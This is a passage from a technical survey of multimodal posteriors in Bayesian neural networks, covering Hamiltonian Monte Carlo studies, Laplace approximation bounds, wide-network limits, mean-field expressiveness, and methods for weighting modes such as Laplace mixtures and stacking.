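They then compared the modes on ten test sets with the same proportions as the training data but fresh noise. The mode containing the MAP estimate assigned the highest average log probability to the training data but did worse than the full average on the test data. The other mode fit the training data worst and had the best average result on the test data.

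Averaging therefore did not beat the better mode. Its advantage is not having to choose a mode, and here the training fit would have favored the worse one. The experiment used a single training set, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Yallup and colleagues also argue that ensembles and gradient-based samplers are unlikely to weight modes correctly, because the chance of ending up in a mode need not match its posterior probability. They put the practical limit of nested sampling, which does measure the weights, at around 1,000 parameters. *Nested Slice Sampling* (2026) adapts the method to GPUs. Larger networks have so far required gradient-based samplers.

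### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on an image classifier

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made an ambitious attempt to sample a larger network accurately in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. Their main network was a ResNet-20 variant with roughly 270,000 weights, trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. To keep the posterior well defined, they used no data augmentation and replaced batch normalization, which makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others. They also sampled a text classifier trained on IMDB film reviews.

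Each iteration of HMC gives the weights a random momentum and simulates their motion as if they were a particle sliding over the loss surface. The simulation takes many small steps, each requiring the gradient over the entire training set. A final accept-or-reject decision, the Metropolis-Hastings correction, removes the error from the finite step size.

Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each simulated path to π/2 times the standard deviation of the prior. For a Gaussian with the prior's width, this is a quarter of an oscillation and yields an independent sample. At their step size of 10⁻⁵, drawing one sample of the image classifier's weights took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains on 512 of Google's TPU processors, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data.

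The chains agreed much more on predictions than on weights. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on IMDB. R-hat was also low for most weights but very high for some, so the chains were clearly sampling different regions of weight space. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one.

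Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions with a wide variety of functions. In a two-dimensional slice through three samples from the same HMC chain, each sample appeared to lie in a separate peak. HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so the chain must have traveled between them by a route outside the slice. If so, a Gaussian around one of these samples would miss functions that the chain can reach without crossing any barrier, as in the ring-shaped posterior of the two-weight example.

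They also measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced HMC's predictions. Agreement is the percentage of images for which two methods predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over images. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and similar alterations.

| Method compared with HMC | Agreement, ordinary images | Total variation, ordinary images | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
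|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than variational inference did, as one would expect if a single Gaussian misses important functions. But mean-field variational inference also ignores correlations between weights, so we cannot attribute the difference to missing modes alone. The comparison did not include a Laplace approximation.

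Methods closer to HMC were not always more accurate. On ordinary test images, HMC classified 89.6 percent correctly, the deep ensemble 88.5 percent and a single network 83.4 percent. On corrupted images, the deep ensemble got 77.0 percent, while HMC and the single network both got about 71 percent.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

If the chains missed parts of the posterior, they are an unreliable reference for other methods. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule this out, because a region that no chain has visited could hold most of the probability. They report no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions.

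In the discussion *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* on the Stan statistical software forum, one participant objected that an R-hat threshold of 1.1 is loose, since current advice is to require 1.01. Nine percent of the CIFAR-10 probabilities failed even the looser test. Matthew Hoffman, one of the paper's authors, replied that reordered hidden units could not fully explain the poor mixing, because R-hat was also high for some predictions. He was not sure that anyone, including his own team, had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network.

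Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the published samples in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* and found stronger evidence. All three chains predicted the same class for 90 percent of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60 percent under some corruptions. To estimate how much disagreement would come from the limited number of samples, they simulated new chains by resampling from the first chain. The simulated chains agreed on more than 94 percent of the images in every case. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each chain had explored only part of the predictive distribution and that further chains would probably find more of it.

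The 94 percent figure is somewhat too favorable a standard because the simulation treats samples as independent. Successive HMC samples can be correlated, which makes a real chain's average less certain than the simulation suggests. Part of the disagreement could therefore arise because the chains move slowly through one connected region, not because they are confined to separate ones. In either case, a single chain missed predictions that the posterior supports.

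In the blog post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq objects instead that agreement on predictions does not show that the chains spent the right amount of time in each region of weight space. He thinks they probably jumped rapidly between regions and gave too much weight to small ones, which generalize poorly. He starts from the premise that accurate Bayesian averaging should not do worse than ordinary training. But HMC did better than ordinary training on the standard test images and lost its advantage only on the corrupted ones, which no longer follow the distribution that the model assumes.

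The mechanism Bushnaq proposes is also unlikely. The Metropolis-Hastings correction keeps the posterior as the sampler's long-run distribution, so chains that moved freely between regions would eventually visit each in the right proportion. More plausibly, the chains rarely move between regions, so the share of samples from each region depends mostly on where the chains started. But he is still right that chains can agree with one another and all have the same wrong mode weights.

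The three chains are therefore better evidence that predictions vary across the posterior than of exactly how much they vary. Their disagreement on corrupted images shows that long runs from different starts can settle on clearly different predictions. On ordinary test images the chains mostly agreed, and one chain captured most of what all three did. A region of the posterior that the chains missed could add to the uncertainty, or reduce it if that region held most of the probability.

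### More chains or longer chains

With smaller networks, researchers can run more chains and vary their number and length separately. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) did this on six regression datasets, using the No-U-Turn Sampler with up to 12 chains and 8,000 samples per chain. The networks had up to seven hidden layers of at most 64 units each.

Using more chains or more samples per chain improved the probability assigned to test data. Additional chains improved this probability more than the average prediction, so they mainly improved the uncertainty estimates. On a dataset of airfoil noise measurements, the intervals were too narrow with few chains or few samples, and their coverage approached the intended level as either number grew.

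Predictions differed substantially between chains even when the combined model was well calibrated. Sommer and colleagues therefore argue that a convergence test should not penalize such differences, and they check each chain separately. This avoids mistaking useful differences for a failure to converge, but it doesn't test whether the chains represent each mode in proportion to its probability.

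In a seven-layer network, individual weights formed separate clusters in the first layer but not in the middle layers. Kobialka and colleagues later found the same pattern. Sommer and colleagues suggest that connections to the input restrict what the first layer's units can do, while units in the middle layers can exchange roles more easily. If so, the number of chains needed may grow much more slowly than the number of weights.

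Many chains failed completely, especially in ReLU networks, where they often got stuck near a poor starting point. For one comparison with other methods, Sommer and colleagues kept only chains that predicted better than linear regression, so the result was not a plain sample from the posterior. To avoid these failures, they started each chain from a separately trained network. On the airfoil data, a deep ensemble gave the test targets an average log probability density of 0.19. Sampling from the same starting points raised this to 0.50 with ten samples and 0.58 with 1,000. Sampling around each mode therefore added information that a deep ensemble lacks.

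*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) made this approach much faster with a different sampler. It moves through weight space at constant speed, while the gradient and random noise change its direction. Each chain used 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1.1 million for the No-U-Turn Sampler in the same setting. The sampler is faster partly because it omits the Metropolis-Hastings correction, which leaves the samples slightly biased. A small step size is meant to keep this bias below the other errors.

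Their classification results allow a rough comparison between exploring around one trained network and combining chains from several starting points. The table gives the average log probability of the correct class on test data, where higher is better. The last column is the improvement from a single network to a single chain, divided by the improvement from a single network to all chains.

| Dataset and type of network | Parameters | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | All chains | Share of gain from one chain |
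|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere, fully connected | 850 | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 | over 99% |
| Income, fully connected | 2,386 | −0.334 | −0.315 | −0.318 | −0.313 | 90% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 | 14% |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger convolutional | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 | 94% |
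| IMDB, attention (v2) | 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 | 7% |
| IMDB, attention (v1) | 68,448 | −0.550 | −0.546 | −0.544 | −0.544 | 67% |
| IMDB, attention (v3) | 106,190 | −0.509 | −0.493 | −0.507 | −0.491 | 89% |

The share of the gain that one chain achieves does not consistently rise or fall with network size. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, one chain achieved little of the gain in the small network and nearly all of it in the larger one. Among the IMDB networks, the share ranges from 7 to 89 percent, although the middle value is based on a total gain of only 0.006.

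This share is only an indirect measure of how much separate modes matter. A high share does not mean that a Laplace approximation would do as well, because a chain can move beyond the region that a Gaussian would describe. A low share can arise because some chains are poor and the others compensate for them. In the small Fashion-MNIST network, the average chain classified 76.7 percent of test images correctly and the combined chains 88.5 percent, which is consistent with that explanation.

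All these methods weight the chains equally, regardless of how probable their modes are. Reweighting the samples afterward would help only with modes that a chain has already reached. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (Cherradi, Janati El Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at 0 and 10. A reweighting scheme that starts near 0 converges to the full mixture if every step is computed exactly, but with 5,000 samples per step it never reaches the second peak. The paper's method adds random moves to search for new regions.

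### Recent samplers and the limits of network size

For large networks, computing the gradient over the whole training set takes too long, so samplers estimate it from small batches. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, extended the 2025 method to use such estimates. They prove that the sampler's long-run distribution differs from the posterior if the gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as it usually is. Their correction rescales each weight by its estimated noise. In a ten-dimensional test with correlated noise, the correction reduced a measure of squared bias from 0.502 to 0.055, compared with 0.0001 for the version using exact gradients.

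The corrected sampler still improved predictions in much larger networks. For ResNet-18, with 11.2 million weights, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.0 percent for a deep ensemble to 91.4 percent, and the average log probability from −0.303 to −0.260. For an image transformer with 22 million weights, accuracy rose only from 76.9 to 77.3 percent, while the log probability improved from −0.986 to −0.771. However, a sampler with a known bias can improve predictions without representing the posterior's modes correctly.

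Even with exact gradients, a sampler can stay near its starting point in a medium-sized network. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) reports four chains started from different MAP estimates, each with a budget of ten million gradient evaluations. The Boomerang sampler used the Laplace covariance at its starting point and moved in small orbits around that point. In the medium-sized network, its chains never left the neighborhood of their MAP estimates, and results varied about as much between chains as between train-test splits. For the other samplers, results varied several times more between splits than between chains, although the paper does not claim that those samplers fully converged either.

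*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that sampling is still feasible when the aim is to estimate a few summaries, such as the average test error, rather than the full distribution over weights. Even then, it predicts biases when the posterior is sharply concentrated and the number of training examples is large relative to the width.

In networks with under a thousand to a few hundred thousand weights, chains started from different points often give different predictions, and combining them usually helps. But only the nine-parameter experiment measured how much posterior probability each mode holds. Nested sampling could extend such measurements to networks of about 1,000 parameters. In larger networks, the samplers described here can show that a single mode leaves out plausible predictions, but not how much posterior probability those predictions have.

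## When one mode is enough

A single-mode approximation predicts well if the rest of the posterior has negligible weight or makes the same predictions. Equivalent modes always make the same predictions. For modes that compute different functions, the usual arguments that one mode is enough rely on large datasets or very wide networks.

### Enough data to identify the weights

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem is the classical reason to expect a posterior with one Gaussian peak. Suppose n independent examples come from a model with true weights w₀. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches

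N(ŵ, I(w₀)⁻¹/n)

as n grows. Here ŵ is the maximum likelihood estimate, and I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. For regression with Gaussian noise, it is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)/σ² over the input distribution.

The theorem requires that enough data can distinguish w₀ from every other setting, which rules out a distant second mode. The one-weight model fails this condition if all measurements are at x = 0, but not if some are at x = 1. If the true weight is 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, each measurement at x = 1 lowers the log-likelihood of w = −1 relative to w = 1 by about 200 nats on average. The theorem also requires an invertible Fisher matrix and a prior density that is continuous and positive near w₀. As *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) points out, the theorem concerns the exact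 posterior of a model specified in advance, so it does not directly cover a Bayesian output layer on features learned from the same data.

The theorem describes a limit. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, bounds the error of the Laplace approximation at a finite n, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.02, an interval that contains 95 percent of the outputs sampled from the Laplace approximation contains between 93 and 97 percent of the exact posterior's outputs. For d weights, the bound is essentially

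TV ≤ δ d / √(2n)

where δ measures how quickly the curvature of the log posterior changes near the MAP estimate. The approximation is therefore accurate if n is much larger than d², whereas most earlier results required more than d³. Katsevich used the bound to prove the Bernstein-von Mises theorem for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, and for multinomial data. The proof assumes that the negative log posterior is convex, so it excludes a second peak from the start.

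Even without that assumption, the bound may be of little use for neural networks, because d/√n can be very large. It is about 1,300 for the image classifier that Izmailov and colleagues sampled. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for that classifier unless δ is tiny.

Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, replace d with an effective dimension, which can be much smaller. In suitable problems, it is roughly the number of directions in which the data outweigh the prior. Their bound has the form

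TV ≤ τ · d_eff + P(outside U) + Q(outside U)

where U is a neighborhood of the MAP estimate in which the curvature changes little, P is the posterior and Q is the Laplace approximation. The factor τ typically falls as 1/√n, so the effective dimension must be well below √n, which is about 200 for the image classifier. In their main example, reconstructing a function from noisy, smoothed measurements, the resulting bound does not depend on d at all.

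A second mode affects the bound through P(outside U). If that mode holds 30 percent of the posterior, the bound stays above 0.3 no matter how much data there is. Katsevich and Spokoiny do not need convexity for this bound, but they assume a unique MAP estimate. Using the bound also requires a separate argument that little probability lies outside U. Egéa and colleagues note that most recent error bounds for the Laplace approximation consider posteriors with one mode. These bounds quantify how well a Gaussian fits a peak once other modes have been ruled out.

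### Redundant weights and the Fisher matrix

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular at a given weight setting if the Fisher matrix is positive definite there, and singular otherwise. It describes neural networks of virtually any architecture as singular. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), the Fisher matrix of an overparameterized network loses rank along the set of weights that fit exactly. If the weights can move along a curve without changing the function, the derivative of the output along that curve is zero at every input. The Fisher matrix then has a zero eigenvalue, so the covariance I⁻¹/n in the theorem does not exist.

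A Fisher matrix can be singular even if only one weight setting fits. Take the two-weight model f(x; w, v) = w² + v² + wx, with targets exactly on the line 1 + x and equally many inputs at −1 and 1. Only w = 1, v = 0 fits perfectly. But the derivative of f with respect to v is 2v, which is zero there for every x, so the Fisher matrix is singular. If v moves slightly away from zero and w adjusts to compensate, the average squared error rises only as 0.2v⁴.

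The posterior of v is therefore not Gaussian, and its width shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of v falls from about 0.10 with 100 examples to 0.03 with 10,000. A Gauss-Newton Laplace approximation gets no curvature from the data in this direction, so it keeps the full prior variance at any n. Networks sampled from it can fit badly, as in the underfitting experiments described earlier. Linearized Laplace avoids this because its predictions do not depend on v. The exact predictions depend on v only through v², which shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, so ignoring v matters less as n grows.

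The estimated marginal likelihood is less accurate. In singular learning theory, the real log canonical threshold λ replaces d/2 as the coefficient of log n in the complexity penalty. Here λ is ½ + ¼ = ¾, whereas two regular weights would give 1. The Laplace estimate includes no penalty for v that grows with n, so it overstates the marginal likelihood by a factor that grows as n^(1/4). Estimated mode weights can therefore be wrong even if each mode's predictions are accurate.

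When the Fisher matrix is singular, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but a single mode may still predict well. If changing the weights in some direction has no effect on any output, uncertainty in that direction is harmless. But the Fisher matrix is an average over the input distribution, so a direction that is harmless for ordinary photographs may still affect predictions for corrupted ones.

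### Very wide networks

In an infinitely wide network, predictions can form a single peak even though the data never identify the weights. Consider a network with one hidden layer of M units, whose output weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1/M. The output is a sum of M small random terms, so by the central limit theorem, the joint prior distribution of the outputs at any finite set of inputs becomes Gaussian as M grows. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits the result to Neal (1996) and notes that it requires weights of finite variance. Lee and colleagues (2018), among others, extended it to deep networks.

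Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that if the prior over functions converges as the network widens, the posterior does too, provided the likelihood is fixed, bounded and continuous. This holds because the likelihood depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, so the posterior over functions is the prior reweighted by the likelihood. When the limiting prior is a Gaussian process and the noise is Gaussian, the limit is ordinary Gaussian process regression, where every prediction has one peak.

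In a wide network, the other peaks in Fisher and Marzouk's mixture give nearly the same predictions, so the mixture collapses to one Gaussian. This happens because each entry of their similarity matrix K is an average over hidden units. With many units, almost all random hidden layers have nearly the same K and nearly the same similarities to a new input.

Hron and colleagues checked the convergence with rejection sampling, which draws weights from the prior and accepts them with a probability proportional to their likelihood. This gives exact posterior samples and cannot get stuck in one mode, but it is feasible only for small datasets. They made 2 million draws for a network with three hidden layers at each of four widths from 1 to 1,000, and accepted between 3,187 and 8,596 draws per width. The mean and covariance of the predictions approached those of the Gaussian process as the width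 increased.

For classification, the limiting posterior is not Gaussian because the likelihood is not. However, the posterior for each output before the softmax still has a single peak, because the usual cross-entropy likelihood is log-concave in the outputs and multiplying it by a Gaussian prior preserves log-concavity.

A Laplace approximation can have the wrong mean or variance even when the predictive distribution has a single peak. In the infinite-width limit, an exact Bayesian output layer on one random hidden layer gives the correct predictive distribution. This argument assumes that the hidden layer is typical of the prior, and a MAP estimate need not be typical. A high-dimensional Gaussian has its highest density at zero but almost all its probability far from zero, so weight decay can lead to hidden weights much smaller than a typical draw. A Bayesian output layer on trained features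 may therefore give the wrong predictive distribution.

### Why the variance can still fail to shrink

The Gaussian process limit keeps the training set and the input dimension fixed while the width grows. Fisher and Marzouk increased the width, training set size and input dimension in proportion and found that the predictive variance did not shrink. The two results are compatible because their setups differ.

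First, the limit determines the shape of the predictive distribution but not its width, so a single peak can stay broad, as in the earlier linear example.

Second, the entries of K vary between random layers by an amount proportional to 1/√M. With a fixed number of examples, the resulting differences in marginal likelihood vanish as M grows, so the data provide no evidence for one layer over another. If the number of examples grows with M, these differences can add up and give unusual hidden layers most of the posterior weight. Fisher and Marzouk's constructed hidden layers are unusual because they match K to the targets.

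### When hidden features adapt to the data

The fixed K has a price, because the hidden layers do not learn features suited to the task. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study a different limit in which they do. The prior probability that a wide network has an unusual matrix κ in place of the typical K is roughly exp(−M·I(κ)), where I(κ) is a cost that is zero for the typical matrix. A fixed likelihood cannot compensate for this penalty as M grows. They therefore shrink the outputs by √M and raise the likelihood to the power M. The posterior then concentrates on the matrix that minimizes

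I(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ + Id)⁻¹ y

where y contains the training targets and Id is the identity matrix. The second term is lower if the hidden layer responds similarly to inputs with similar targets. Unless all targets are zero, the best matrix differs from the Gaussian process one.

With one hidden layer, adapting features cannot bring back separate predictive peaks, which could otherwise arise if two different matrices κ had the same lowest cost. Both terms of the cost are convex in κ, so the average of two equally good matrices is at least as good as either. A wide layer can achieve this average by arranging half its units in one way and half in the other. The combined cost of predictions and matrices is also convex, so the most probable predictions cannot form separate groups. This argument no longer applies with more hidden layers, because the cost of one layer's matrix then depends on the best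 choice for the layers before it.

The result also describes a posterior whose likelihood is raised to the power M, not the ordinary posterior. This gives the data more influence as the network widens, which itself narrows the predictions. Papagiannouli and colleagues tested the theory numerically only on networks with one hidden layer.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies a network that learns from data generated by another network of the same kind, where the width grows with the amount of data. Below a critical amount of data, much of the target function acts as noise for the learner. Beyond it, the learner's hidden weights begin to align with those of the generating network. For odd activation functions such as tanh, the test error stays constant up to that point and then drops suddenly. If the weights aligned completely,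 the remaining modes would be equivalent and one would be enough. The predicted transition can be tested in simulations, but real data rarely come from a network of the same architecture.

### Two predictive peaks from one Gaussian

As the earlier tanh example showed, a single Gaussian over the weights can produce a prediction with several peaks. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) prove that, for a regression network with two hidden layers, a mean-field Gaussian, in which all weights are independent, can approximate the density of almost any predictive distribution arbitrarily closely. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, states that this includes distributions with several modes.

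With D inputs, the first hidden layer needs at least D + 1 units, and the second may have to be extremely wide. The activation function must be non-polynomial, non-periodic and essentially monotonic. The target distribution must have a continuous cumulative distribution function and a density that is continuous, finite and positive everywhere.

The proof uses one unit of the first layer as a source of randomness. Its incoming weights are close to zero and its bias is a standard Gaussian variable Z, so its value varies between sampled networks but hardly depends on the input. The other D units pass on the input with very little noise. The rest of the network is almost deterministic and approximates

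g(Z, x) = Fₓ⁻¹(Φ(Z))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and Fₓ is that of the target prediction at x. Φ(Z) is uniform between 0 and 1, and applying Fₓ⁻¹ to a uniform variable gives the target distribution.

For example, suppose the target has 60 percent of its probability around 1 and 40 percent around −1. The network must then map values of Z below about −0.25 to outputs near −1, and higher values to outputs near 1. Forty percent of a standard Gaussian lies below −0.25, so both peaks get the right share.

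The proposition covers the predictions at each input separately, so it does not guarantee that the sampled functions match the plausible ones. In the one-weight model, the two plausible functions are roughly 1 + x and 1 − x. The construction above always maps a high Z to the higher prediction, so at both x = 1 and x = −1, a high Z gives 2 and a low Z gives 0. The sampled functions resemble 1 + |x| and 1 − |x|, which are both wrong, although their distribution at each input is correct. A different function of Z could avoid this.

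The existence of such a Gaussian does not mean that training finds it. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the construction needs very small weight variances and possibly a very wide network, both of which can make the evidence lower bound very low. If the prior standard deviation of a weight is 1, reducing its standard deviation to 0.01 adds at least 4.1 nats to the divergence from the prior. A thousand such weights add more than 4,000 nats, although some of this increase is unavoidable if the data already determine those weights. By contrast, an approximation that already fits one of two equal modes perfectly can gain at most 0.69 nats by covering the other. Maximizing the evidence lower bound therefore does little to favor the construction, and the Laplace approximation does not search for it.

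### What one hidden layer cannot represent

With one hidden layer, mean-field Gaussians are much more limited. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the variance of such a ReLU network's output between two inputs p and q. Suppose the line segment from p to q passes through the origin, and r is a point on it that is closer to the origin than both. Then

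Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

The same bound holds if the segment crosses at a right angle a plane where one input coordinate is zero, and r is closer to that plane than either end is. With one input, for example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both −1 and 1, it can be at most 0.14 anywhere between them. So the approximation cannot be confident at two separated groups of data and much less confident in the gap.

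The main reason is the independence of the weights. For fixed hidden weights, the variance of the output is

Σᵢ Var[aᵢ] hᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

where aᵢ are the output weights, hᵢ(x) the outputs of the ReLU units and b the output bias. Each squared ReLU output is a convex function of the input, so their weighted sum cannot bulge upward between two points. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and allow a bulge. Uncertainty about the hidden weights adds a second part to the variance, which is not always convex but obeys restrictions strong enough for the bound.

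Mean-field variational inference can limit how uncertain a network's predictions are between clusters of data, but the exact posterior does not have this limit. On data in two clusters, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with 50 hidden units gave almost the same predictions as the infinite-width Gaussian process, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field variational inference was about as confident between the clusters as at them. The limit comes from assuming that the weights are independent, so this overconfidence can occur even if the posterior has only one mode, and finding it does not show that an approximation has missed another.

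The error can make active learning worse than random selection. In active learning, each new training example is the one whose prediction is most uncertain. Foong and colleagues tested this on a 14-dimensional dataset on ship propulsion, starting with five examples and adding 50. With the Gaussian process for one hidden layer, the test error was 0.12 under random selection and 0.04 under active learning. With mean-field inference, active learning raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, because it never selected examples from many of the clusters near the center of the data.

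### Does adding layers help in practice?

Foong and colleagues also prove that, with two hidden layers, a mean-field Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions. Farquhar's proposition extends this to the full predictive distribution at each input, but the two groups disagree about what training finds.

Foong and colleagues found that networks with up to ten hidden layers were still often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the two clusters. They then started training from a mean-field Gaussian that already had suitable uncertainty in the gap, and optimizing the evidence lower bound removed that uncertainty. This is strong evidence that the objective is partly responsible for the overconfidence, since the optimizer moved away from a good solution.

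Farquhar objects that these networks and datasets are much smaller than those normally used in deep learning. The one-layer theorem also covers only regression and certain line segments, and its extension to larger regions becomes very loose in high dimensions. With ten inputs, the extension could allow the variance in the middle to be 1,024 times the average at the corners of the surrounding box. In his own experiment, a network with three layers of 100 units showed more uncertainty between two groups of data, though less than HMC did. But he first chose among settings that changed the balance between the prior and the data by up to a factor of 1,000. The result shows that variational training can produce such uncertainty, but doesn't show that it does so reliably under a fixed prior.

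Farquhar and colleagues also compared independent and correlated Gaussians fitted to HMC samples from networks with about 1,000 weights. Assuming independence made the fit much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank rapidly with depth. They deliberately kept only the dominant mode of the samples, so the comparison supports using mean-field approximations to describe one mode in a deep network, but does not measure the uncertainty that other modes would add.

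## Approximations that cover several modes, and how much they gain

A Gaussian can describe one mode accurately and still miss the predictions of other modes. To include those modes, we can train several networks from different random starts, fit a Gaussian around each network's weights, and average their predictions. We then have to choose how much weight to give each mode and check whether any improvement comes from covering more of the posterior.

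### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

Suppose K training runs end at the weight settings w₁ to w_K. A mixture of Laplace approximations replaces the posterior with

p(w | D) ≈ Σₖ πₖ N(wₖ, Hₖ⁻¹)

where Hₖ is the Hessian of the negative log posterior at wₖ and the weights πₖ add up to 1. Its predictive distribution is the average of the K individual predictive distributions, with the same weights. A deep ensemble is the special case in which every Gaussian has zero width and every weight is 1/K.

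In the one-weight model, equally weighted Gaussians at w = 1 and w = −1 give a predictive variance of 1.0125 at x = 1 before noise, while the Gaussian at w = 1 alone gives 0.0225. Nearly all of the difference is variance between the modes, so a deep ensemble that found both modes would also capture it. At the training input x = 0, the mixture and the single Gaussian both give 0.01, while the ensemble gives zero.

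The mixture can only include modes that training finds. If each run has a 40 percent chance of ending in a particular mode, five runs all miss it about 8 percent of the time. If the chance is 10 percent, they all miss it about 59 percent of the time.

In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) combined last-layer Laplace approximations from several networks, keeping each network's hidden layers fixed. Fitting these approximations adds little computation to an existing ensemble. Because the hidden layers differ between networks, the mixture also includes some uncertainty about hidden weights, which a single last-layer approximation leaves out.

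Malmström, Skog and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks*, draw one output from each network's linearized Laplace approximation and average these draws before the softmax. They describe the result as multimodal, but a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so it has only one mode. For example, if two networks predict 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of independent draws cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14. An equal mixture of the two distributions would keep both peaks and have a standard deviation of 1.02.

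Their method still improved calibration. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.63, compared with 1.08 for a single Laplace approximation and 1.19 for a deep ensemble. But it was worse than the deep ensemble at telling handwritten digits, which the networks had trained on, from pictures of clothing. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random digit ranks as more familiar than a random picture of clothing, was 0.87 for their method and 0.94 for the deep ensemble. Averaging away the networks' disagreement may have contributed to the lower score, but it can't be the only cause, because another of their methods also produces a single Gaussian and reached 0.95.

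### Weighting modes by height and curvature

If the modes are well separated, the posterior probability around each one is approximately the integral of its Gaussian. This gives the mode weight

πₖ = p(D, wₖ) |Hₖ|^(−1/2) / Σⱼ p(D, wⱼ) |Hⱼ|^(−1/2)

The first factor is the height of the peak, and the second is proportional to its volume. Suppose mode A is 2 nats higher than mode B, but B is twice as wide in three directions. A's peak is 7.4 times as high, which alone would give A 88 percent of the weight. But B has eight times the volume, so A's actual share is 48 percent.

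In large networks, small errors in the curvature can dominate this calculation. If one mode appears 1 percent wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its estimated volume is about 21,000 times as large.

Eschenhagen and colleagues weighted the modes equally because, they argue, networks that differ only in their random starts represent the same model and should have equal marginal likelihoods. That is true for the model as a whole, but a mode's weight depends on the marginal likelihood of the region around it, which can differ between modes. They also report that the estimates for individual networks varied very little, but a last-layer estimate leaves out how wide each mode is in the hidden weights.

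Weighting the modes equally does little harm if their true weights are similar. In the earlier example, modes with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predict 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Equal weights give a variance of 1.04 instead of the correct 1.00, while the larger mode alone gives 0.04. But if the true weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the correct variance would be 0.08, and equal weights would overstate it 13-fold.

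Weighting modes by their height and curvature also requires removing duplicates. If three of five networks end in one mode and two in another that is equally probable, applying the formula to all five gives the first mode 60 percent of the weight instead of 50. Equivalent modes cause the same problem and are harder to recognize because their network parameters differ.

### Stacking on held-out data

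Stacking chooses the weights that give the best predictions on data that the approximations have not used. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, apply it to separate modes or sampling runs of one model. They choose the weights that maximize

Σᵢ log Σₖ πₖ pₖ(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ)

where pₖ is the predictive distribution from run k. Leaving out each example in turn would normally require repeating every run many times. Yao and colleagues instead reweight the existing samples by 1/p(yᵢ | w), which removes the influence of example i, and limit the largest of these factors to keep the estimate stable. This does not work for single point estimates, so for those they set aside a separate validation set.

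Stacking weights can be very different from posterior weights. Suppose mode A assigns a probability of 0.9 to the observed outcome in 60 of 100 held-out cases and 0.1 in the other 40, and mode B does the reverse. Stacking chooses the best mixture for these cases, which gives A a weight of 0.625. If the same 100 cases were training data and the modes were otherwise equally probable, A's posterior probability would be 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, times B's.

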